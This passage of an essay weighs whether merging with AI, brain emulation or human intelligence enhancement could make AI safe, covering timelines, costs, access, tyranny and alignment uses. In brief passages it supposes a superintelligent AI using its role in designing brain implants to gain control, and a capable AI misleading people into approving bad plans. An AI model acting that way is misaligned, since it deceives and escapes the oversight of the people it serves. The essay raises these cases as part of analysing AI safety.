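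The amount of tissue needed is a further difficulty. Suppose an AI starts level with one human brain and doubles in ability every year, and that added tissue works as well as the brain's own. After ten years, a person who relied on tissue alone would need the equivalent of 1,024 brains, which would weigh about 1.4 tonnes. A person who also had a machine part would need less, but by Kitamura's own argument the tissue would have to keep growing for as long as the AI did, or the person could no longer consent to what the machine part was doing. Kitamura acknowledges as a limitation that the model doesn't cover how quickly anyone could develop such technology.

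## Whether merging could come in time, and for whom

The timing premise requires merging to come early enough to matter and to reach enough people. These requirements partly conflict, because expensive new technology usually reaches a few people years before everyone else.

### Kurzweil's dates and his record

Kurzweil gives the most complete timetable. In a March 2025 talk in the web collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he predicted human-level AI by 2029, direct connections between brains and the cloud in the 2030s, and the Singularity in 2045, when people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports his view that AI may need a few more years after 2029 to match the best people at things like writing Oscar-winning screenplays.

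Even if Kurzweil is right about every date, human-level AI will exist for one to ten years before the first brains are connected to the cloud, and for 16 years before the Singularity. In an October 2024 interview, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the 16-year gap was so long when AI sometimes doubled in power every few months. Kurzweil answered that he expects exponential growth rather than a sudden jump, and that the Singularity involves people merging with AI. His answer explains the dates, but it doesn't explain how people would be any safer during those 16 years.

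His record suggests which of these dates to trust more. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029. By his own account, about 80 percent of the experts at a Stanford conference the next year agreed that it would come but thought it would take a century. His date now looks much better than theirs. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about him, credits him with foreseeing that a computer would beat people at chess by 2000 and that military drones would be common by 2009.

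Kurzweil has put the accuracy of his own predictions at 86 percent. *Assessing Kurzweil*, an independent assessment of his forecasts for 2009, concludes that he cannot claim more than 50 percent, which is still respectable for forecasts made ten years ahead. He did worse on 2019. Volunteers scored 105 statements he had made about that year in 1999, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that they rated 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true and 52 percent false, with the rest weakly false or impossible to decide.

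He has been better at predicting computing than wearable devices or medicine. All five forecasts that the volunteers unanimously judged false concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls so lifelike that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. He also claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty. If his AI date holds and his interface date slips, the dangerous gap grows. For example, if interfaces take twice as long as he thinks, a link that he expected in 2035, ten years after the talk, would arrive in 2045.

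Kurzweil bases his dates on exponential trends, especially the falling price of computing. He also charts milestones in evolution and technology that seem to arrive faster and faster. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the chart shows only a countdown to the present, and that anyone who lists recent events in more detail than ancient ones will get a similar curve. The trend in computing is real, but cheaper chips don't shorten the time doctors need to watch patients for side effects.

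### Waiting for the clinic

Musk told Axios in 2018 that his interface was "probably on the order of a decade" away. Eight years later, Neuralink's implants are still far from symbiosis with AI. Works in Progress' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025) noted that no interface yet had approval for use outside clinical trials, and that people in the field expected the first American approvals within five years. China approved one in March 2026. These devices are for patients, and companies would need further trials before selling them to healthy people.

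Implant trials are slow for reasons that have little to do with computing. If each generation of implant takes seven years from first patient to approval (an invented but plausible figure), a company starting in 2026 would have its third generation approved in 2047. AI companies can release several models in a year.

Altman's Merge Labs hopes to avoid surgery, but it too is thinking about the effort "in decades rather than years", according to Observer. Its ultrasound method has to read the brain through the skull, which reduces resolution. R&D World points out that making neurons visible on ultrasound would mean delivering genes into them, and that gene delivery faces safety and regulatory hurdles. Avoiding surgery may therefore save less time than expected.

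### How far brain emulation has got

Uploading needs much more than an interface does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the right behaviour, from an emulation, which produces it through the same internal causes as the original brain. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

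To build an emulation, researchers have to record the activity of neurons in living brains, map the wiring of dead brains (the map is called a connectome) and combine the two in a model. The table shows their progress, according to Zanichelli and colleagues and an essay by the report's project lead, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
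| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | All of it, in about ten worms | Some basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All of it | Whole brain, for a few behaviours such as feeding |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, still being checked | Pieces of the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unchecked | All the neurons, with guessed wiring |

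The fruit fly model is the most impressive of these. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley fed simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons and let the activity spread through a real fly brain's wiring diagram. The resulting activity matched recordings from live flies reasonably well. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere with feeding, and the model couldn't fly, socialise or learn.

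The human model shows that computing power alone achieves little. A team at Fudan University in China simulated all 86 billion neurons of the human brain on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

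Recording is further behind than mapping. The best attempts to record all of an animal's neurons at once cover about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in a worm, mostly too slowly to catch every signal. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers would instead have to infer what a human neuron does from its shape, connections and chemistry, which they don't yet know how to do reliably.

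The cost of mapping has fallen quickly, from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030. That would reduce the total to $86 billion if it also applied to human neurons, but these are much larger and harder to trace.

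Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a larval fish within three to eight years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same range, but its estimate is not independent because one of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report. Schons suggests that emulating a mouse brain could cost about $1 billion and happen in the 2030s, and that emulating a human brain could cost tens of billions of dollars and happen in the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human date could be 20 to 50 years too early, which would move it to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

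Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would probably be a generic human rather than a copy of a particular person. He doesn't estimate when researchers could take the further step of copying a specific person with all their memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum memo written with help from an AI model, adds that most existing brain models leave out long-term learning. The rules by which connections change over hours and days depend on poorly understood chemistry. The memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble someone after years on a drug, recognisable but with a changed personality. Anyone who wanted to upload to keep their values would have good reason to wait until researchers had fixed this.

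### The two calendars

Forecasts for AI also vary widely. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set itself the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The forum memo predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, will probably arrive within five to ten years. At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050. That forecast assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and it uses a demanding definition, under which AI has to outdo the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

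| Period | AI | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 to 2029 | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher; Kurzweil's date for human-level AI | End of the decade Musk mentioned in 2018 |
| 2030s | AGI, in the forum memo's likeliest range | Kurzweil's link to the cloud; Schons's mouse emulation |
| 2040s | | Kurzweil's Singularity; Schons's optimistic date for a generic human emulation |
| 2050 | AGI, for the institute's median expert | |
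| Late 2060s to late 2090s | | Human emulation, if Schons's date is 20 to 50 years too early |

Some of these dates are targets and others are forecasts, and they refer to different kinds of AI. An automated researcher could greatly speed up progress towards superintelligence while still being unable to do most people's jobs. But if the fast forecasts are right, merging would come a decade or more after the AI they predict. One of Altman's own companies is aiming for an automated researcher in 2028, while the other is working on a timescale of decades.

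If the median expert is right, merging and human-level AI would arrive much closer together. Good interfaces might be common by 2050, and a human emulation might exist by then. A supporter of merging can therefore predict slow AI to defend the premise that merging could come in time. Kurzweil can't, because he expects human-level AI in 2029. Slow AI would also mean less help with the neuroscience, which could delay merging too.

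### If AI invents the merger

Kurzweil would probably reply that advanced AI will do the inventing. He already expects people to build the interfaces with the help of superhuman AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* makes the milder claim that AI will speed up the bioengineering, neuroscience and device engineering behind Merge Labs' products.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that paying people to check a mouse connectome for errors would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a program that Schons says cuts this work by a factor of about 80. If that saving held for a whole mouse brain, the cost would fall to about $90 million to $260 million.

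Schons nevertheless doubts that AI will speed up every step, because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go only as fast as the chemistry allows. The forum memo tries to estimate how long the remaining work would take if a superintelligence did all the thinking. Technicians would still have to grow neurons and wait for them to mature, test the method on at least one whole mouse brain, and spend several weeks preparing the human brain before they could scan it. The memo puts the total at about six months if everything goes right the first time, and more realistically at over a year.

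A year is far better than several decades. But a superintelligence would be at large throughout that year, and nobody would have merged with it. The reply therefore leads in a circle:

1. Merging comes in time only if a superintelligent AI builds it.
2. That AI has no human part, because the merger doesn't exist yet.
3. It must nevertheless do no great harm in the meantime and then build the merger properly.
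4. So people must already have made a superintelligence that behaves well, by some means other than merging.
5. So merging is not what made the AI safe.

The third step would require a lot of trust in the AI, because people would be letting it design a device to put in their heads and might be unable to check the design. If the AI aimed to control people, this would give it a very good opportunity.

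Merging could still be worthwhile despite the circle. Chalmers allowed that AI might come first and help people enhance themselves, and those people could be very glad of the enhancement. Merging might also help preserve a good situation, for instance if somebody later built a less friendly AI, though by then people would also have an aligned superintelligence to help with that.

A supporter could deny the first step, since AI might become very good at neuroscience while people could still control it. The program that checks connectomes traces neurons and doesn't pursue goals in the world, and a collection of such tools might bring an interface forward by many years. But AI research happens almost entirely on computers, whereas brain research has to wait for tissue and patients. If that waiting takes up half of a 20-year neuroscience project, even perfect tools can only cut the project to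 10 years. AI good enough to speed up the other half would probably speed up AI research by more.

Governments or companies could also agree to hold AI below superintelligence until the neuroscience caught up, while still allowing the narrow tools. For human emulation, that would take more than twenty years on Schons's optimistic date, and possibly seventy. If they could hold AI back that long, they would already have another way to control the danger, at least while the agreement lasted. Merging would then give them a reason to end the slowdown eventually, which is a more modest role than its supporters usually claim.

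### Who could afford it

Even if merging came in time, it might be available only to some people. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on and whether billionaires and poor people alike will have the chance to merge. Torres answers the second question "Obviously not," and expects the technology billionaires, who already live in gated communities and have bunkers for the apocalypse, to keep everyone else out of the cloud.

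Kurzweil expects the opposite. Asked in Maclean's *Google’s Ray Kurzweil on the quest to live forever* whether only those who could afford it would benefit from his future, he replied that only the rich had mobile phones twenty years earlier, and that there were now about seven billion. In the 2025 talk he called technology a leveller, and said that anyone with a small subscription can now use the kind of system that only governments once had. Musk's hope that implants will prevent a monopoly of intelligence also depends on the technology becoming widely available.

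Torres's evidence shows how some rich people like to live, but it is weaker evidence of what they would sell. The owners of phone companies made their money by selling to everyone, and Merge Labs says it wants its interfaces to be accessible to anyone. A company can break such a promise, but it would usually have a commercial reason to keep it.

The comparison with phones is also weak because someone who bought a phone ten years late had only missed some convenience, while the first people to merge might become so much more capable than everyone else that they could decide whether others followed. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an uploaded human as cut off from humanity and very powerful, because they think fast and modify their own thinking. So it matters a great deal how long the early stage lasts.

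The forum memo estimates that running one upload at normal speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 20,000 as its central figure. It puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, enough for 2,000 uploads if nobody used the chips for anything else. If a chip cost $2 an hour to rent (an assumed price), one upload would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

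Kurzweil says that the price of information technology halves every year. At that rate, the annual cost would drop to about $43,000 after 13 years, which many people in rich countries could pay. Torres could therefore be right about the first decade and Kurzweil about the second. But supporters of merging want it because they expect AI to change the world quickly, so 13 years might be too long to wait.

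Cheap access also wouldn't give people ownership. If a billion people rented their extra neurons from three companies, many would use the added intelligence but very few would control it. Musk's monopoly would remain, with merged people as its customers. According to Observer, OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs and is working with it, so one group of companies could end up supplying both the interface and the AI it connects to. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes Altman's question about alignment: "aligned to whose values?" People could ask the same about whoever merges first.

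### People who refuse

Torres worries about people who want to merge and can't. Others wouldn't want to merge even if they could, whether because they have religious objections, because they agree with Agar or Schneider that the process might kill them, or because they prefer the mind they have.

People could come under pressure to merge without anyone forcing them. A hospital might prefer surgeons with brain implants because they made fewer mistakes. Once most surgeons had one, insurers might charge more to cover those who didn't, and a young doctor would then have to choose between having an implant put in her brain and finding another career. Parents would face a harder choice, because a child who merged early might do better at school but couldn't properly consent.

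This is a problem for Kurzweil's free market, which relies on buyers to accept or reject each step. Accepting is a meaningful choice only if people can refuse without losing too much. But supporters of merging also argue that people who don't merge will lose their place in the world. The more convincing that argument is, the less freely people can be said to choose.

If many people refused to merge, they would depend on those who merged to leave them alone and share what they needed. Altman's hope that everyone will be on one team does not cover people who decline to join. Laws could protect them, but merged people might soon be writing the laws.

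### Rule through the interface

When an interviewer at the 2025 talk asked Kurzweil why he was confident that people would stay in control, he said he was not totally optimistic, and that superpowers could use the technology to control people. He still expects the benefits to outweigh the harm, as they have with earlier technology, and cites the rise in life expectancy from 35 in 1800 to nearly 80. That history is encouraging, but it doesn't include any technology that tyrants could use from inside people's heads.

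Dictatorships have often ended because people hid what they thought until they could act together, because soldiers refused to shoot, or because a ruler died and the successor changed course. A device that could read attitudes might expose dissidents before they had met. A device that could write to the brain might make obedience feel good or disobedience frightening, for soldiers as well as civilians. If the ruler could upload his mind, his rule might continue after his death. A government with all of these technologies could last far longer than any in history.

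Present devices are nowhere near this. They mostly decode movements or speech that a patient is attempting, and the patient has to help train them. A government would also have to get implants into nearly everyone, including its own police. This would be much easier if people had already bought implants for work or pleasure, because the government could then take over the companies that ran them. In that case, the implants Musk proposes as a remedy for monopoly would have made tyranny easier to impose. Having many independent suppliers, and devices that keep working without a connection, would reduce the danger, though a determined state could ban both. The danger is probably remote, but it deserves attention because people might have no way to undo it.

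Existing laws deal mainly with data. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024, but only where a company uses the data to identify someone. California's law has covered neural data since January 2025 and lets people tell companies to limit how they use it. Montana followed in October 2025 and Connecticut in July 2026. Chile went further in 2021 by protecting brain activity in its constitution. In 2023, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data.

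Fewer rules cover changing the brain. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its preamble lists machine-brain interfaces as one possible means. Medical regulators decide whether a device is safe enough to sell. But neither the ban nor medical approval would require a company to keep running the remote part of somebody's mind.

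UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, comes closer to protecting people who refuse. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use in children and warns employers against using the technology to monitor productivity. It isn't binding, so the young doctor could rely on it only if her country had made it law.

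## What enhancement could do for AI safety short of merging

Brain technology might make AI safer even if nobody merges with AI. niplav cites a 2021 post by the philosopher Robert Long that separates three ways brain interfaces could help: enhancement, merging and aid to alignment. Enhancement makes people more capable. Aid to alignment gives developers better information about human minds, usually by reading brain activity, and leaves the person and the AI as separate as they are now.

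These two uses require much less than merging does. People only have to become good enough at making AI safe before someone builds a dangerous system. They don't have to survive as machines, direct machines from the inside or compete with them.

Supporters don't always distinguish the three. Trent McConaghy's slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, begin with headphones for concentration and messages sent by thought, and end with people moving onto a "competitive substrate" of pure silicon. This is gradual merging, and it has all the problems of merging.

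### More competent humans first

In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom suggested that the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be to enhance human biology first, for instance through genetic engineering, while also improving institutions. He said this would not let people keep up with machines, because computer hardware has far higher limits than any brain. He expected enhancement to bring superintelligence sooner, since smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. But on balance he thought it would be better for more competent people to build and oversee the machines.

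These claims are consistent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people as they are would build superintelligence in 40 years with a 50 percent chance of disaster, and that enhanced people would build it in 30 years with a 30 percent chance. The enhanced people would be safer even though superintelligence would overtake them ten years earlier, because the danger depends on what kind of superintelligence it is. But their greater competence has to make up for ten lost years of safety research. Bostrom judges that it would, but doesn't try to measure the effect.

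Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, also favour enhancement. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think alignment is solvable in principle but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only feels right. They compare these researchers to alchemists who were sure they were close to making gold. Most sciences can recover from such mistakes because people learn from failed experiments, but a failed attempt to align a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

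Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice their own rationalisations and expect an idea to work only when it would. They point out that Einstein found general relativity mostly by hard thinking, from slight experimental hints. But he also spent much of his later life on a unified theory that failed. Great ability clearly helps people find deep ideas, but it is less clear that it helps them recognise which of their ideas are wrong.

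Supporters of having enhanced researchers solve alignment prefer this plan to asking an AI to do it, because an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be dangerous and people couldn't check its answer. Enhanced researchers would have ordinary human brains and feelings, and would only need to become clever enough to solve the problem. This leaves much less room for enhancement to corrupt their motives than a millionfold expansion of intelligence would.

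### Ways to raise intelligence

The book's website has a second page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, which invites scientists and funders to get in touch and links to a survey of methods by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement and writes online as tsvibt. The goal in his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* is to have many people seven standard deviations above average in mental ability. (One standard deviation equals 15 points on an IQ test.) Only one person in a trillion would reach that level, so there is only about a 1 percent chance that anyone alive does.

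| Route | Possible gain, according to tsvibt | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing genes before birth | 50 IQ points or more | Healthy development of the embryo; consent; the time children take to grow up |
| Editing genes in adult brains | At best 30 to 45 IQ points | Reaching enough brain cells; damage to DNA; childhood learning is over |
| Drugs that change how brain cells behave | Unknown | Harm to existing skills and mental health |
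| Links between brain regions, or between brains | Unknown | Too few connections; electrodes kill neurons |
| Emulation | Not limited by the size of a skull | Difficulty; distorted values; could lead to dangerous AI |

tsvibt is confident only about the first route. The calculation behind the 50 points starts from genetic scores that explain over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or about one third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise its expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations. That would be an enormous change, but it is less than half of tsvibt's goal unless the parents are already exceptional or the scores improve. It also assumes that genetic effects measured in ordinary people keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed.

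The main technical problem is that an embryo also needs the right chemical marks on its DNA, which control when genes are active, and scientists don't fully know how to produce them. A commenter under a later tsvibt essay guesses that $200 million to $1 billion could solve the technical problems in 5 to 10 years. The children would then need 20 to 25 years to grow up before any of them could work as researchers, according to a critic in the comments on *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a 2026 forum post. On these estimates, work begun in 2026 would produce its first researchers between about 2051 and 2061.

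Only methods for adults could help much sooner, and tsvibt is doubtful about all of them. In the overview, tsvibt dismisses existing cognitive drugs and ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce". A more ambitious drug might restore a childlike capacity for learning, but could also damage what the adult brain has already learned.

Nobody knows what program a computer linked to a brain could run that would be useful to neurons. tsvibt is more interested in linking brain tissue to brain tissue. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of a human brain and a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication between regions matters a great deal for intelligence. tsvibt guesses that a large effect would need over a million artificial connections, at least a hundred times as many as present implants provide.

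Starting with smaller gains in intelligence may not be easier. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* points out that the hard part is finding good reason to think a method raises general intelligence at all. Anyone who had such a method could probably strengthen it.

### Reading what people want

Developers already train AI systems on people's judgements, such as which of two answers they prefer. Choosing between two answers provides at most one bit of information, and a rating from 1 to 10 provides at most 3.3. If an interface could read fifteen reactions at once, such as amusement, disgust and unease, each on a ten-point scale, it could provide up to 50 bits. Few people could report that much about themselves. The slow pace of deliberate thought wouldn't limit the interface, because the person wouldn't have to choose what to send.

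niplav describes one way to use such signals. An AI shows a person possible outcomes, the interface records how desirable each one seems, and the AI looks for ways to bring about the best. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* outlines another, in which researchers label a large collection of brain recordings with the values and traits they correspond to and train a model on the result.

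A brain-data decoder has to be trained on labels, which would come from what people say or do. Brain data therefore can't start out more trustworthy than ordinary ratings, though a decoder trained on clear cases might help with unclear ones. Reactions also differ from values. A medical student may feel sick at her first operation and still be sure that the patient should have it. An AI trained on her brain's first response would learn to avoid surgery.

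A capable AI could also win her approval by making a bad plan sound good, as it could without an interface. More detailed signals would make this harder only if they also revealed that she had been misled, but she wouldn't feel misled if the deception had worked. These methods look most useful as extra evidence about people's reactions, though facial expressions or heart rate might provide some of the same evidence without an implant.

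### Learning from the brain's design

Neuroscience could also help without anyone wearing a device. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a roadmap by researchers from Princeton, MIT, the Allen Institute and elsewhere, begins from the fact that humans are the only agents known to have general intelligence. People cope well with situations unlike any they have met, explore without constantly hurting themselves, understand what a speaker means beyond the literal words, and cooperate. The roadmap evaluates several ways to give AI these strengths:

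- copying how the brain represents and processes information, and its overall architecture
- building senses and movement by imitating data from brains and bodies
- adjusting existing AI systems with brain recordings
- using the methods of neuroscience to find out what happens inside artificial networks
- enlarging AI designs based on theories of human thinking

The first and last of these would probably make AI more capable as well as safer. An AI that handled unfamiliar situations as well as a person would be less likely to make mistakes, but it would also be better at pursuing a bad aim. Human brains don't guarantee good aims either. Using neuroscience to inspect artificial networks carries less of this risk because it directly produces knowledge about existing systems, though that knowledge can also help engineers build more capable ones.

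### Emulated researchers

If a computer could emulate a good researcher's brain at high speed, alignment research might advance by decades while AI development advanced by months. A hundred emulations running 100 times faster than a biological brain would do 10,000 researcher-years of thinking in a year. niplav thinks this would probably help if people used the emulations more for safety work than for building stronger AI.

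The order in which the technology arrives is a serious problem. In his Conversation article, Bostrom expected that attempts at emulation would first produce "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying any particular person. A crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind might come next. A faithful copy of a kind and careful researcher would come last. He considered neuromorphic AI an undesirable path because its makers could succeed in building it before they properly understood it.

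tsvibt gives a reason to expect the distortion to affect values in particular. Structures deep in the brain do much to shape what people want, and they are more varied than the cortex, so scientists would need more work to model them accurately. Engineers in a hurry might get the reasoning right first and fill in the rest with whatever seemed to run. In *SFF's HSEE grant round human intelligence amplification* (2026), tsvibt says somebody would have to change his mind about safety before he would want to support an emulation project.

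Even perfect copies would be hard to supervise. If a person outside took ten seconds to answer a question, an emulation running at 100 times normal speed would experience a wait of about 17 minutes. In a calendar year it would live through a century, mostly in the company of other emulations, and its views might change a great deal. Its supervisors could run it more slowly or pause it often, but they would lose much of the speed that made the plan attractive.

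### Buterin's defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, includes brain interfaces in a wider programme he calls d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm and that spread power widely, such as air filters against pandemics and secure software.

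He argues that interfaces belong in this programme because they could let people communicate their thoughts and intentions in much more detail, including from one mind to another through a machine. Groups that understood each other better might cooperate better and be harder to deceive. This is plausible for people who already trust each other. But a channel that conveys intentions more vividly could also make a skilled liar more convincing, so how well it protects against deception depends on how the device works and who controls it.

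Buterin also gives interfaces a larger role. He would have people build AI as tools now, tighten the feedback between people and machines over time, and eventually merge with AI to form a superintelligence that is "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us".

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't just wait for good technologies to mature but must also slow down the dangerous ones. In response, he proposes making users of AI legally liable for harm, along with the companies that build or supply it. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. So in the scenario that worries his critics most, he relies on law and control of hardware, and brain interfaces contribute little.

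*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* raises the further concern that technologies for increasing intelligence, including genetic engineering and emulation, may favour attackers, because a small lead in intelligence could become a very large lead in offensive power. Spreading enhancement widely would eventually narrow such leads, but the first people to be enhanced would be ahead until then.

### Dangerous research speeds up too

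One objection is that enhanced people could work on anything, including the AI systems that make enhancement seem necessary. Suppose that at the present pace, dangerous AI needs 20 more years of research and making it safe needs 30. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, they take 10 and 15 years, so dangerous AI still arrives before the research that would make it safe is finished, and it arrives 10 years sooner than it would have without enhancement.

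Let T_d and T_s be the years of dangerous and safety research still needed, and let k_d and k_s be the factors by which enhancement speeds them up. Safety research finishes first only if

k_s / k_d > T_s / T_d.

In the example, safety research has to speed up more than 1.5 times as much as dangerous research. Delay makes this harder. If enhancement arrives after 10 years, dangerous research has 10 years left and safety research has 20, so safety research has to speed up more than twice as much.

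*HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), tsvibt's long list of arguments against his own project, includes several reasons why enhancement might help safety research less than it helps AI development. People who build stronger AI can work side by side in large numbers, run experiments, see at once whether they worked, and combine their results. In alignment, the worst problems may appear only in systems too dangerous to test. Progress there often means learning why a whole class of solutions fails, and new researchers must absorb those lessons before they can contribute. Money and status also draw talented people towards building AI.

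Enhancement might help least with politics, because persuading the public and negotiating treaties take time that greater intelligence can't reduce much. If an effective treaty takes 15 years however intelligent people are, it would arrive in time for AI that is 20 years away, but too late if enhancement shortened those 20 years to 10.

tsvibt nevertheless thinks enhancement would lower the risk. tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, offers a short argument called the reversal test. Making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level happened to be the safest. So more intelligence would probably help. The first step is weaker than it looks, because people who weren't clever enough to build AGI would face no danger from it. *HIA and X-risk part 2* also suggests why the present level might be special: laws and customs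 have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could leave them unable to cope.

His better arguments concern what very intelligent people would do differently. They might see the danger clearly enough to stop building AI, and if many of them said so, other researchers would find it hard to dismiss them. If they were curing diseases themselves, there would also be less reason to gamble on a machine that might. And it may take exceptional ability to make any progress on some problems. The calculation above doesn't account for this last possibility. If people as they are would never solve alignment, T_s is infinite, and more time would not help without enhancement.

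### Intelligence and wisdom

niplav observes that the people now building advanced AI are already highly intelligent. If their work is a mistake, they lack wisdom. In that case, interfaces that raised only intelligence would do no good on balance if they reached both these researchers and those working on safety.

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimates that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145 and says that almost none of them work on the risks of AI. Other estimates in the discussion run from 1 million to 7.5 million, but the argument holds with those numbers too. This is fair evidence that intelligence doesn't automatically lead people to work on AI risk. It is weaker evidence that those who don't are unwise, since many have never studied the question and others have studied it and disagree about the danger.

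tsvibt's essay compares enhancement that raises only IQ to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult without the self-control. The critic of the 2026 forum post proposes offering free cognitive enhancement to people who also accept a moral one, such as greater compassion. That would address the worry if anyone knew how to produce it, but somebody would have to decide what counts as moral improvement, and a government could easily define it as obedience.

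### Where the money would do most

Even if enhancement would help, the same money might do more elsewhere. niplav suggests comparing every proposal with research into what happens inside neural networks, which is practical now and would be useful in many futures. After collecting the arguments, niplav rated brain interfaces about one and a half times as valuable for alignment as before, but still less valuable than that research. The critic of the forum post takes a similar view of enhancement in general and would fund it only as a hedge.

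The argument for funding enhancement as a hedge is stronger for neglected methods than for brain interfaces. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder, planned to give $2 million to $4 million to projects on human enhancement and empowerment. Merge Labs alone has raised at least 60 times as much. A few million dollars would hardly speed up the development of brain interfaces, but it could pay for a large share of the work on questions that no company has a reason to study.

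### When enhancement would help

Yudkowsky and Soares write that making people smarter than Einstein is no plan for surviving 2028 or 2032, and that it can't run alongside an AI race. Their main condition is that governments shut down frontier AI development first. In the calculation above, a halt to dangerous research removes the race, so enhancement only has to make safety work succeed and no longer has to favour it over everything else.

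They also want the enhanced people to be visibly altruistic from the start, to gain intelligence slowly, and to work in a well-designed institution. These conditions are hard to meet with the method most likely to work, because nobody can check whether an embryo is altruistic, and a child engineered to solve alignment might grow up wanting to do something else. tsvibt assumes instead that enhancement would be open to everyone, partly because restricting it would be unfair and hard to enforce. In that case its effect depends on what society rewards its cleverest people for doing, and at present it pays them very well to build AI.

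With adults, an institution could choose people whose conduct it knew and stop enhancing them if they changed for the worse, but the methods for adults may not work. The genetic route would require halting AGI development for 25 to 35 years before the first engineered children were ready to start work on AI safety, and they might then need decades more. Governments would still need a safe way to end the halt, which is why tsvibt writes that "delaying AGI only helps if you have an out".
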